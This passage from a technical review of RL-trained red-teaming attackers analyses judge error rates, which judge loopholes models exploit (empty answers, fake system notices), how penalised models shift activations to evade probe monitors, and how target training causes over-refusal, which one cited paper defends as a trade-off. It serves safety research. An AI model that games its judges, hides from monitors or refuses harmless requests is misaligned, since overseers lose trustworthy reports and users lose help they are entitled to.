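The numerator is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two classes. When the index is positive, training favours true successes, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. At zero the attacker learns nothing systematic, and below zero training favours failures. Rad and colleagues confirmed this reversal in programming tasks by randomly flipping test results.

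The denominator treats the two errors differently. The table assumes that 1% of attempts truly succeed.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures passed | Youden's index | False share of wins | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 85% | 3.6 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 0.595 | 45% | 5.7 |
| No false passes | 85% | 0% | 0.85 | 0% | 9.3 |

The strict judge has a lower index than the lenient one but gives a stronger signal, because false passes increase the spread of the rewards, and dividing by that spread shrinks the gap. If half the attempts succeeded, the lenient judge would do better, with a gap of 1.7 compared with 1.3. A gate for an attacker facing a tough target should therefore err towards rejection. In the programming experiments, the model scored 20.8 under a clean judge. With the index at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and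 14.6 when most were false passes. That difference is fairly small, but these errors were random. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which searches for faults in automatic checkers before training, also prioritises false passes because they are more directly connected to exploitation.

False rejections still hurt training because they leave more groups with no reward to learn from. They can also be systematic. If a similarity model rejects every free paraphrase, the attacker will learn only small edits, and the developer will never see the faults that free paraphrases would have revealed.

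The index also hides differences between kinds of failure. A gate might pass 5% of drifted rewrites overall but 60% of those that reverse the meaning with a single word. The attacker can then learn to produce more of those rewrites, which raises the overall false-pass rate.

### The bank's checks on its own reward

Liu and colleagues built their checks at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia after manual reviews of early tests showed that the reward could overstate the number of confirmed breaks. They set three requirements for the reward. It must be informative, meaning that it separates stronger attacks from weaker ones, though a reward that does this perfectly can still measure the wrong thing. It must be valid, meaning that it reflects a real failure of the safeguards and not a fault in the testing software. It must also have goal integrity, meaning that the credited success belongs to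 the goal the attacker was given.

If the target returns nothing, or the software can't read the judge's output, the attempt gets a compliance score of 1, the score for a target that behaved perfectly, so a failed measurement never counts as a successful attack. The training loop then removes the attempt from the update, because leaving it in with a reward of 0 would teach the attacker to avoid whatever it wrote when the failure occurred.

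Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system without such a rule. A program rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code quality from 1 to 5, and kept the version whose ratings were closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model's output then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Since 3 was closer to the reference average than the 4s and 5s the model had given under its original instructions, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program chose the broken instructions.

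The bank's second safeguard checks the attacker's text. In one task, the target is a detector of personal information, and the attacker must write a text that contains a particular value, such as a given telephone number, but that the detector doesn't flag. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector finds nothing because the value isn't there, and a naive reward counts this as a success. The safeguard therefore checks whether that same value, not just any telephone number, can still be recovered from the text. The loop already gave no credit when a direct text match failed to find the value, but such a match can wrongly reject a value written in an unusual form. So Liu and colleagues compared four other checkers on 800 cases written by the attacker and 1,200 adapted from a public collection.

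| Checker | Balanced accuracy, attacker's cases | Present values missed | Absent values passed | Balanced accuracy, public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived verdicts of a language model | 87.8% | 11.0% | 13.5% | not tested |
| Image reader with text matching | 88.0% | 19.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Opus 4.8, a general language model | 96.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 98.1% |
| Jev, a specialised decision model | 97.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 98.3% |

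Balanced accuracy averages the share of present values that a checker finds and the share of absent values that it reports as absent. The archived model and the image reader have nearly equal balanced accuracy, but their errors differ. If 200 of 1,000 attacks omit the value, the archived model passes 27 of those 200 and rejects 88 valid attacks, while the image reader passes 10 and rejects 152. The image reader is therefore safer if the attacker is likely to learn to omit the value, and more wasteful otherwise.

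Jev leads Opus by only a few cases in 800. The larger difference is speed. Jev takes a median of 0.18 seconds per check, compared with 3.6 for Opus, which matters when every attempt must be checked.

The third safeguard concerns the target's reply and the invented chocolate-cake problem, in which the judge credits a disclosure unrelated to the goal. The bank's scorers already had a rule to veto such credit, but the same language model applied it and could make mistakes. Liu and colleagues searched the logs and found 274 wins where Opus's written reasons suggested that the reply might have broken some other rule. One author read the goal, the success criterion and the reply in each case, and concluded that the attacker had missed its goal every time. Jev, given the policy text, the attack and the reply, rejected 223 of the 274 (81.4%).

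This shows that the judge can award wins for the wrong goal, but not how often it does. The cases were already suspect, and only one person reviewed them. They also don't test whether Jev accepts real successes, since a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On a larger set of logged replies, Jev credited only 66.5% of the breaks that Opus had credited. The rest may include both Opus's errors and real successes that Jev missed, and the study has no independent labels to separate them.

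The same difficulty affects Laya, a small model that the bank trained on Opus's verdicts. Training raised Laya's agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. But a model trained on a judge's verdicts also learns the judge's errors, and Liu and colleagues did not report testing Laya on the 274 cases.

Liu and colleagues also didn't train an attacker with the new checkers instead of the old judge. The study therefore shows that the reward contained errors, but not that the attacker had learned to exploit them or that better checks would have produced a better attacker. Liu and colleagues do point out that the errors could spread because the loop doesn't control how often a goal recurs, so a goal that earns credit for the wrong reason may come up again.

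### Predicting which loophole an attacker will find

A developer who tests a judge may find more weaknesses than they have time to repair. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose ranking them before training by exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training. A model can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces the exploit and the judge sometimes accepts it. Exposure is the product of these two rates and the number of attempts in a training step.

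Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where a language model judged whether each answer matched a reference. Earlier work had shown that such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or an unsupported claim to be correct. They measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 patterns like these. The model they planned to train produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they added the patterns to its earlier training at different rates. This let them vary how often the model produced a pattern independently of how often the judge accepted it.

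The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-pass rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the model produced most often in only 2. Six further runs used two patterns each, chosen so that one had the higher exposure and the other either had the higher false-pass rate or was produced more often. The table shows two of these six runs, with 256 attempts per step.

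| Run | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appeal to authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Unsupported claim to be correct | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Unsupported claim to be correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 2 | Imitation system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted which exploit would appear first in all six cases. It also predicted the timing fairly well, since doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the exploit took hold. In the main runs, no pattern with exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of training.

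A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the model would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the model's own answers and another had 93.3%, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. The false-pass rate alone predicted exploitation better than the count of 6 out of 12 suggests. It scored 0.937 at separating exploited patterns from unexploited ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Knowing how often the model produces each pattern matters most for deciding which weakness to repair first.

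When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs, the model found another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the first. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once that pattern fills most of a group, another that the judge accepts more often can overtake it, as happened in several runs.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries. A false pass gets a larger advantage when few other attempts earn a reward. The judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems, which gave an accepted exploit roughly 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. A pattern gains, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other responses. One pattern with an acceptance rate of 30% failed to spread when the average was 26%. An attacker whose target almost never fails is at much greater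 risk of learning to exploit the judge, because the average acceptance rate is near zero and even a pattern accepted 5% of the time is well above it.

Lyu and colleagues did not study attackers. They tested one small model on one subject, using patterns they had planted themselves, and trained it without a KL penalty. A developer who applies the idea to a rewriting attacker needs a third rate, how often drifted rewrites change the target's answer, because only those that do earn harmfulness reward. Suppose the starting paraphraser reverses the opinion in 0.5% of its rewrites, the fidelity judge passes 60% of these, and 95% of those change the answer. The attacker would then receive about 29 undeserved rewards in 10,000 attempts. If the paraphraser drops half the review in 4% of its rewrites, the judge passes 5% of these, and 30% of those change the answer, the attacker would receive 6. The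 reversals are the more urgent problem, although the paraphraser produces them an eighth as often.

### Tuning a judge on a small sample

Developers often adjust a judge's instructions or thresholds until it agrees with a set of human labels. Wahi did this for the judge of code quality. On the 15 software directories used for tuning, the judge's ratings were identical to the reference ratings 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, with the same instructions, they were identical 51.9% of the time. If the 54 include the tuning directories, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

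Part of the drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 directories, and a language model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39, so the figure for all 54 mostly measures agreement with another model. The 80% figure also has a standard error of about 10 points because the sample of 15 is so small. Even so, the 80% is not a good estimate of how the judge would perform on new code, and the same would apply to a fidelity threshold tuned on a few dozen rewrites.

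Four rounds of revisions to the judge's instructions, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, did not raise agreement above its starting level. It stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which meant agreement on five more directories.

Measuring a judge's errors on a larger sample won't help if the sample differs from the texts the judge will score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's replies can become less reliable on another's. Training also changes the attacker's texts, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the rates of false passes and false rejections on the trained model's output at the start and end of training. For an attacker, this means having people label a sample of attempts from late in training, including some the judge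 rejected, because accepted attempts can reveal only false passes.

A second automatic judge, such as the classifier Zhao and colleagues used to rescore DiveR-CT's prompts, takes less labour but may share the first judge's weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured this overlap in a programming task. On the same outputs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training.

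### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

When a judge flags an attempt as unfaithful, the developer can penalise it or remove it from the update. A penalty trains the model away from attempts that the judge flags, which can lead it either to behave better or to avoid detection. Wong and colleagues compared penalties with removal in the programming task, where a model could earn full reward by overriding the tests instead of solving the problem. Their monitors were either language models that read the output or probes, small classifiers that read the trained model's internal activations.

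Only large or frequent penalties suppressed the cheating, and weak ones had no effect. But when the penalty made up more of the reward, the model's internal activations shifted further from what the probe could recognise. With the heaviest graded penalty, the model ended up producing only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Discarding flagged attempts stopped the shift in activations completely. The model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, because those attempts stayed in the update with their full reward. When language models were the monitors, discarding flagged attempts worked no better than penalising them. Fidelity judges usually read only the text, so the result for language-model monitors is more relevant to attackers. It gives no reason to expect that discarding alone would prevent drift.

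Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time. These matched or beat the real monitors, including those that had been at least as accurate before training, because the model could learn what the real monitors overlooked but could not predict random errors.

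## Training target models against faithful attackers

Training a target model on unfaithful attacks can teach it the wrong behaviour. Suppose a test request asks for help breaking into a neighbour's house, and the attacker rewrites it as a question about how locks work. A good target answers the question. If the training software still treats the request as harmful, it counts the answer as a failure and teaches the target to refuse questions about locks. Researchers call this over-refusal. If the attacker instead turns a question about locks into a request for help with a burglary, training can teach the target that helping is acceptable.

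The damage depends on whether the label describes the original request or the attacker's rewrite. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a target alternately and gives the attacker no reward for fidelity. The attacker rewrites a seed request that is already labelled harmful or harmless. The target earns one reward for a safe reply and another for refusing or answering as the seed's label requires. Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, uses the same two rewards, but a classifier labels the rewritten request. The table shows the target's total if every reward or penalty has a size of 1.

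| Seed | Rewrite | Target's reply | Total, seed's label | Total, rewrite's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Refusal | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless | Refusal | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless answer | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Refusal | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful answer | 0 | −2 |

Under the seed's label, the target earns more for refusing the question about locks than for answering it, and it earns the same whether it helps with the burglary or refuses. The reward also encourages the attacker to drift. Apart from a formatting term, the attacker's reward is the negative of the target's. Against a target that handles every request correctly, the attacker therefore earns −2 for a faithful rewrite and 0 for turning a harmful request into a harmless one.

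### One model on both sides

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays attacker and target, and each side reasons privately before it writes. The attacker's reward has four terms:

- a reward if the target's reply is harmful, and a penalty if it is not
- a reward if the target answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and a penalty otherwise
- a reward or penalty for formatting
- a reward if the classifier puts the rewrite in the same category as its seed, and a penalty if it does not

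The target receives the opposite of the first two terms, plus its own formatting term.

Because the labels come from the rewrites, a rewrite that drifts from its seed is still labeled correctly here unless the classifier errs. The fidelity term is there to keep the target's training balanced between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the target gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful rewrites and refuses 5% of harmless ones. The attacker's average reward from the two terms about the target's reply is then −1.2 on harmful rewrites and −1.9 on harmless ones. Without the fidelity term, the attacker would gain 0.7 by turning harmless seeds into harmful requests, and the target would see fewer and fewer requests that it should answer. The fidelity term lowers the attacker's reward by 2 when it makes this change.

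The choice of seeds gives further protection. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are harmless, and half of each group goes to the target unrewritten. Even if the attacker made every rewrite harmful, a quarter of the target's requests would still be harmless. A skewed mix seems to matter. *ShallowDefend* (2026) varied the mix for a target trained on conversations and found that extra harmful examples made it more robust but greatly increased over-refusal, while extra harmless ones reduced over-refusal only slightly.

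The fidelity term has a fixed weight, so it can fail to keep the attacker faithful when the target is weak. In the example above, turning harmless seeds harmful increases the attacker's average reward once the target gives harmful answers to more than 52.5% of harmful requests. This may explain why, when the researchers trained the attacker alone against a target that never improved, its attacks kept succeeding but the share of rewrites in the right category fell to about 60%. An attacker that wrote only harmful requests would have had 50% in the right category.

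The category check is also much looser than a check on meaning. In one published example, the attacker was given a question about what led to the rise of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and instead asked which prophecy had triggered the civil war. Both questions are harmless, so the rewrite should receive the fidelity reward. When the shared model was Llama 3.1 8B, about 25% of the sampled attacks were refusals to write an attack. A refusal is harmless text, so it would probably also pass the check when the seed is harmless.

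The Self-RedTeam paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the target replies safely to every prompt. A target that refuses everything also meets this condition, so the theorem does not rule out over-refusal. The paper treats the fidelity and formatting terms as soft versions of constraints on the two sides, and states that the theorem still holds under the constraints. But the proof relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a target that refuses everything, and the constraints forbid both, so the proof would need changing.

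The results below are for the full method, which also fine-tunes the model on ordinary conversations. WildJailbreak contains both test attacks and harmless requests worded to look like attacks. XSTest contains plainer harmless requests that sound unsafe. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
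|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

Attacks on the four ordinary models succeeded much less often after training. Over-refusal in these models rose by one to five points on one test and fell slightly on the other. The model without safety training, which had the most to learn, ended up refusing about a fifth of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

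The paper reports no run without the fidelity term, so it doesn't isolate that term's effect. Its closest comparison is with a target trained on a fixed set of requests with no attacker, which measures the effect of having any attacker at all. For the 14B model, 50.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the target trained on fixed requests, compared with 37.2% against the target trained by self-play. The first target answered 98.8% of the harmless requests and the second answered 96.9%.

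Another test shows that the fidelity reward doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself. The reward was part of the method throughout, but without private reasoning or the additional fine-tuning, the Llama model answered only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Restoring private reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding the fine-tuning as well raised it to 93.6%.

### Leaving unfaithful attacks out of the target's training

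A developer can also stop an unfaithful attack from affecting the target's training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system called AdvGame. A judge compares two replies to the same attack, and the target learns to prefer the winner. If the attack has lost the seed's meaning, the judge has no sensible basis for preferring either reply, so each wins with probability one half. In the attacker's training, a faithful attack always beats an unfaithful one.

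A random winner still has some effect on the target. Let *d* be how far training has moved the log odds between the two replies from their value under the starting model. The average loss is then

−½ log *σ*(*βd*) − ½ log *σ*(−*βd*)

where *σ* is the sigmoid function and *β* sets the strength of the preference. This is smallest at *d* = 0, so an unfaithful attack draws the target back towards its original behaviour. That is safer than teaching it to refuse a harmless request, but it can undo a little of what faithful attacks have taught. Skipping the comparison would avoid this.

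### Alternating updates and a reward for helpfulness

In the co-training part of AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues update the attacker for ten steps while the target stays fixed, then update the target for ten steps. Half of each target batch consists of harmful goals, which the attacker turns into attacks. The other half consists of harmless requests, which reach the target unchanged, so the attacker can't shift their meaning.

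On harmful goals, the target earns 1 − *A*, where *A* is the graded-gate score for the reply. On harmless requests, it earns the product of its relevance and detail scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A target that refused everything would earn full reward on harmful goals but almost none on harmless requests. A fixed rule also gives the target no reward if it answers an English request mostly in another script, since it could otherwise learn to evade the judge by switching languages.

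Complete drift does little damage under this scheme, because *A* is then close to 0 and the target earns about 1 whether it answers or refuses. Partial drift is riskier, because if the attack asks a harmless question about the goal's subject, a detailed answer can still have an *A* of 0.5. The target then earns 0.5 for answering and 1 for refusing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their targets with those of the two other systems, whose figures they took from Paulus and colleagues. Every target began as Qwen2.5 7B.

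| Training | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

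Training against the larger attacker produced a safer target, but that target also refused more harmless requests (11.2% of those from WildJailbreak, compared with 4.4%). Each AdvGRPO row comes from a single training run.

The XSTest column should be read with caution. It gives 82.8% for Self-RedTeam, but Self-RedTeam's own paper reports that the same kind of target answered 96.0% of the requests, and Wen and colleagues measured 90.4% on the released model. Self-RedTeam slightly reduced over-refusal according to its own paper but increased it according to the other two measurements. XSTest has 250 harmless requests, so sampling error is only about two points. The rest of the gap, which is larger than most of the differences between methods, must come from factors such as the model version, the generation settings or the judge used to detect refusals.

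### The three-seed ablation

Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. In one version, a plain weighted sum replaced the separate normalisation of reward terms. In another, the two models alternated after every step instead of every ten. In the last, the attacker began untrained. Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation.

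| Version | HarmBench attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 95.6% ± 1.8 |
| Plain weighted sum | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 96.8% ± 2.1 |
| Switching every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 96.3% ± 1.0 |
| Untrained attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |

The weighted sum raised the average success of WildJailbreak attacks by 8.6 points, but with three runs per version, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. On HarmBench, the difference is 1 point, with a standard error of about 3. These results are compatible with either a substantial benefit from separate normalisation or none. The weighted sum also had a worse average on two other sets of attacks, but all four tests used the same three runs per version, so the results are not independent.

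Separate normalisation may instead make the outcome more consistent, since the spread on WildJailbreak was almost three times as large without it, but three runs of each version provide only weak evidence. If both versions had the same true spread and roughly normal results, a ratio this large in that direction would still occur about 12% of the time.

The ablation also gives little evidence about drift. Each of the target's groups contains only one kind of reward, so separate normalisation hardly changes the target's update. The attacker's groups combine the reply score with the prompt score, which includes fidelity, so any effect on safety probably came through the attacker. But the researchers measured only the target in this test, and it could have ended up less safe because the attacker was weaker, less varied or less faithful.

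### An intent judge and a target that refuses too much

The intent judge in *CHASE* reads the target's reply next to the original request. Its score *I*, from 0 to 1, enters the attacker's reward as a graded gate:

*r* = (1 − *x*) × (*s* + *c*)/2 × *I*

where *x* is 1 if the target refuses and 0 otherwise, *s* scores how specific the reply is, and *c* how convincing.

To check the judge, three of the paper's authors rated 100 pairs of requests and replies. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating and differed from it by 0.17 on average. The rating scale ran from an explicit refusal to a reply that fulfils the whole request, so it measures how completely the target complied as well as whether the subject stayed the same. Clear refusals and full answers are easy to tell apart, which may account for much of the correlation. The replies also mixed model outputs, human-written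 text and constructed examples, so the check doesn't show how the judge performs on the output of a trained attacker.

Fidelity matters a great deal in this system because the target has to refuse every successful attack the researchers collect. They first trained the target by reinforcement learning on about 800 original harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites, with no harmless requests. Answering earned a reward of 0, and refusing earned at least 0.55. The share of rewrites the target refused rose from 0% to 48%.

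They then fine-tuned it on refusals of the rewrites, refusals of the original requests, and helpful answers to ordinary questions. The paper describes these three parts as equal in size, which would give two refusals for every helpful answer, but it also gives the ratio of harmful to harmless examples as one to one.

The researchers measured safety with a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing a harmful reply is, with 0 for a refusal. After one round of training, the average score over five kinds of attack not used in training fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. Two more rounds of training both the attacker and the target lowered it to 0.115. When the researchers replaced their attacker's rewrites with attacks from an existing search method, the reduction after one round was 28.6%. This suggests that the source of the attacks matters, but the two sets of attacks may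 differ in variety and strength as well as fidelity.

The measured rate of over-refusal after the first round varied widely between tests. The target refused none of 100 ordinary questions, which came from the same collection as its helpful training examples. On XSTest, it answered 44.4% of the harmless requests. It answered 96% of those about the privacy of public figures, but 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games. Its score on a general test of conversation also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

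*CHASE* defends these refusals as a deliberate trade-off, because attacks often resemble the harmless requests that the target now refuses. A likely cause is that the target saw such wording only in requests it had to refuse. Even with a perfectly faithful attacker, whose rewrites of harmful requests all remain harmful, the target would still need harmless requests with similar wording to learn the difference. Self-RedTeam supplies them by having its attacker rewrite harmless seed requests too.

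### Whether fidelity makes the target safer without more refusals

All three systems made the target safer while rewarding fidelity in some form, but their effects on over-refusal ranged from almost none to severe.

| System | What the fidelity score checks | Harmless requests in the target's training | XSTest requests answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 7B | Rewrite has the same category as the seed | Half rewritten, half unchanged | 82.8% to 96.0%, depending on the study |
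| AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5 7B | Prompt and reply match the goal | Unchanged, rewarded for helpfulness | 95.6% and 93.6% |
| CHASE, Llama 3.1 8B | Reply fulfils the original request | Ordinary questions, in fine-tuning only | 44.4% |

*CHASE* multiplies its whole reward by the intent score, so it encourages fidelity at least as strongly as the others do, yet its target refused harmless requests most often. The treatment of harmless requests probably explains more of this difference than the fidelity score does, though the models and training methods also differ.

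*MAGIC* trains its target against an attacker that has no fidelity reward. In its tests on Qwen2.5 7B, 19.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. Its target answered 94.5% of XSTest requests, against 90.4% for Self-RedTeam, and 96.8% of harmless WildJailbreak requests, against 98.0%. With the 14B model, it was again safer than Self-RedTeam but answered fewer harmless requests on both tests. A target can therefore become much safer with little over-refusal even if the attacker has no explicit fidelity reward. Such a reward could still help, because *MAGIC* also trains separate models for the attacker and the target, and its KL penalty may have limited drift.

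None of the three systems has a published comparison of the same attacker and target trained with and without the fidelity term. Such a comparison would have to use the same seed mix and helpfulness reward for both versions, and count how many rewrites changed category. It would also need more than a few runs. With the spreads Bullwinkel and colleagues found for their full method, three runs of each version would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points on the difference in XSTest answers and 4.4 points on the difference in WildJailbreak attacks.
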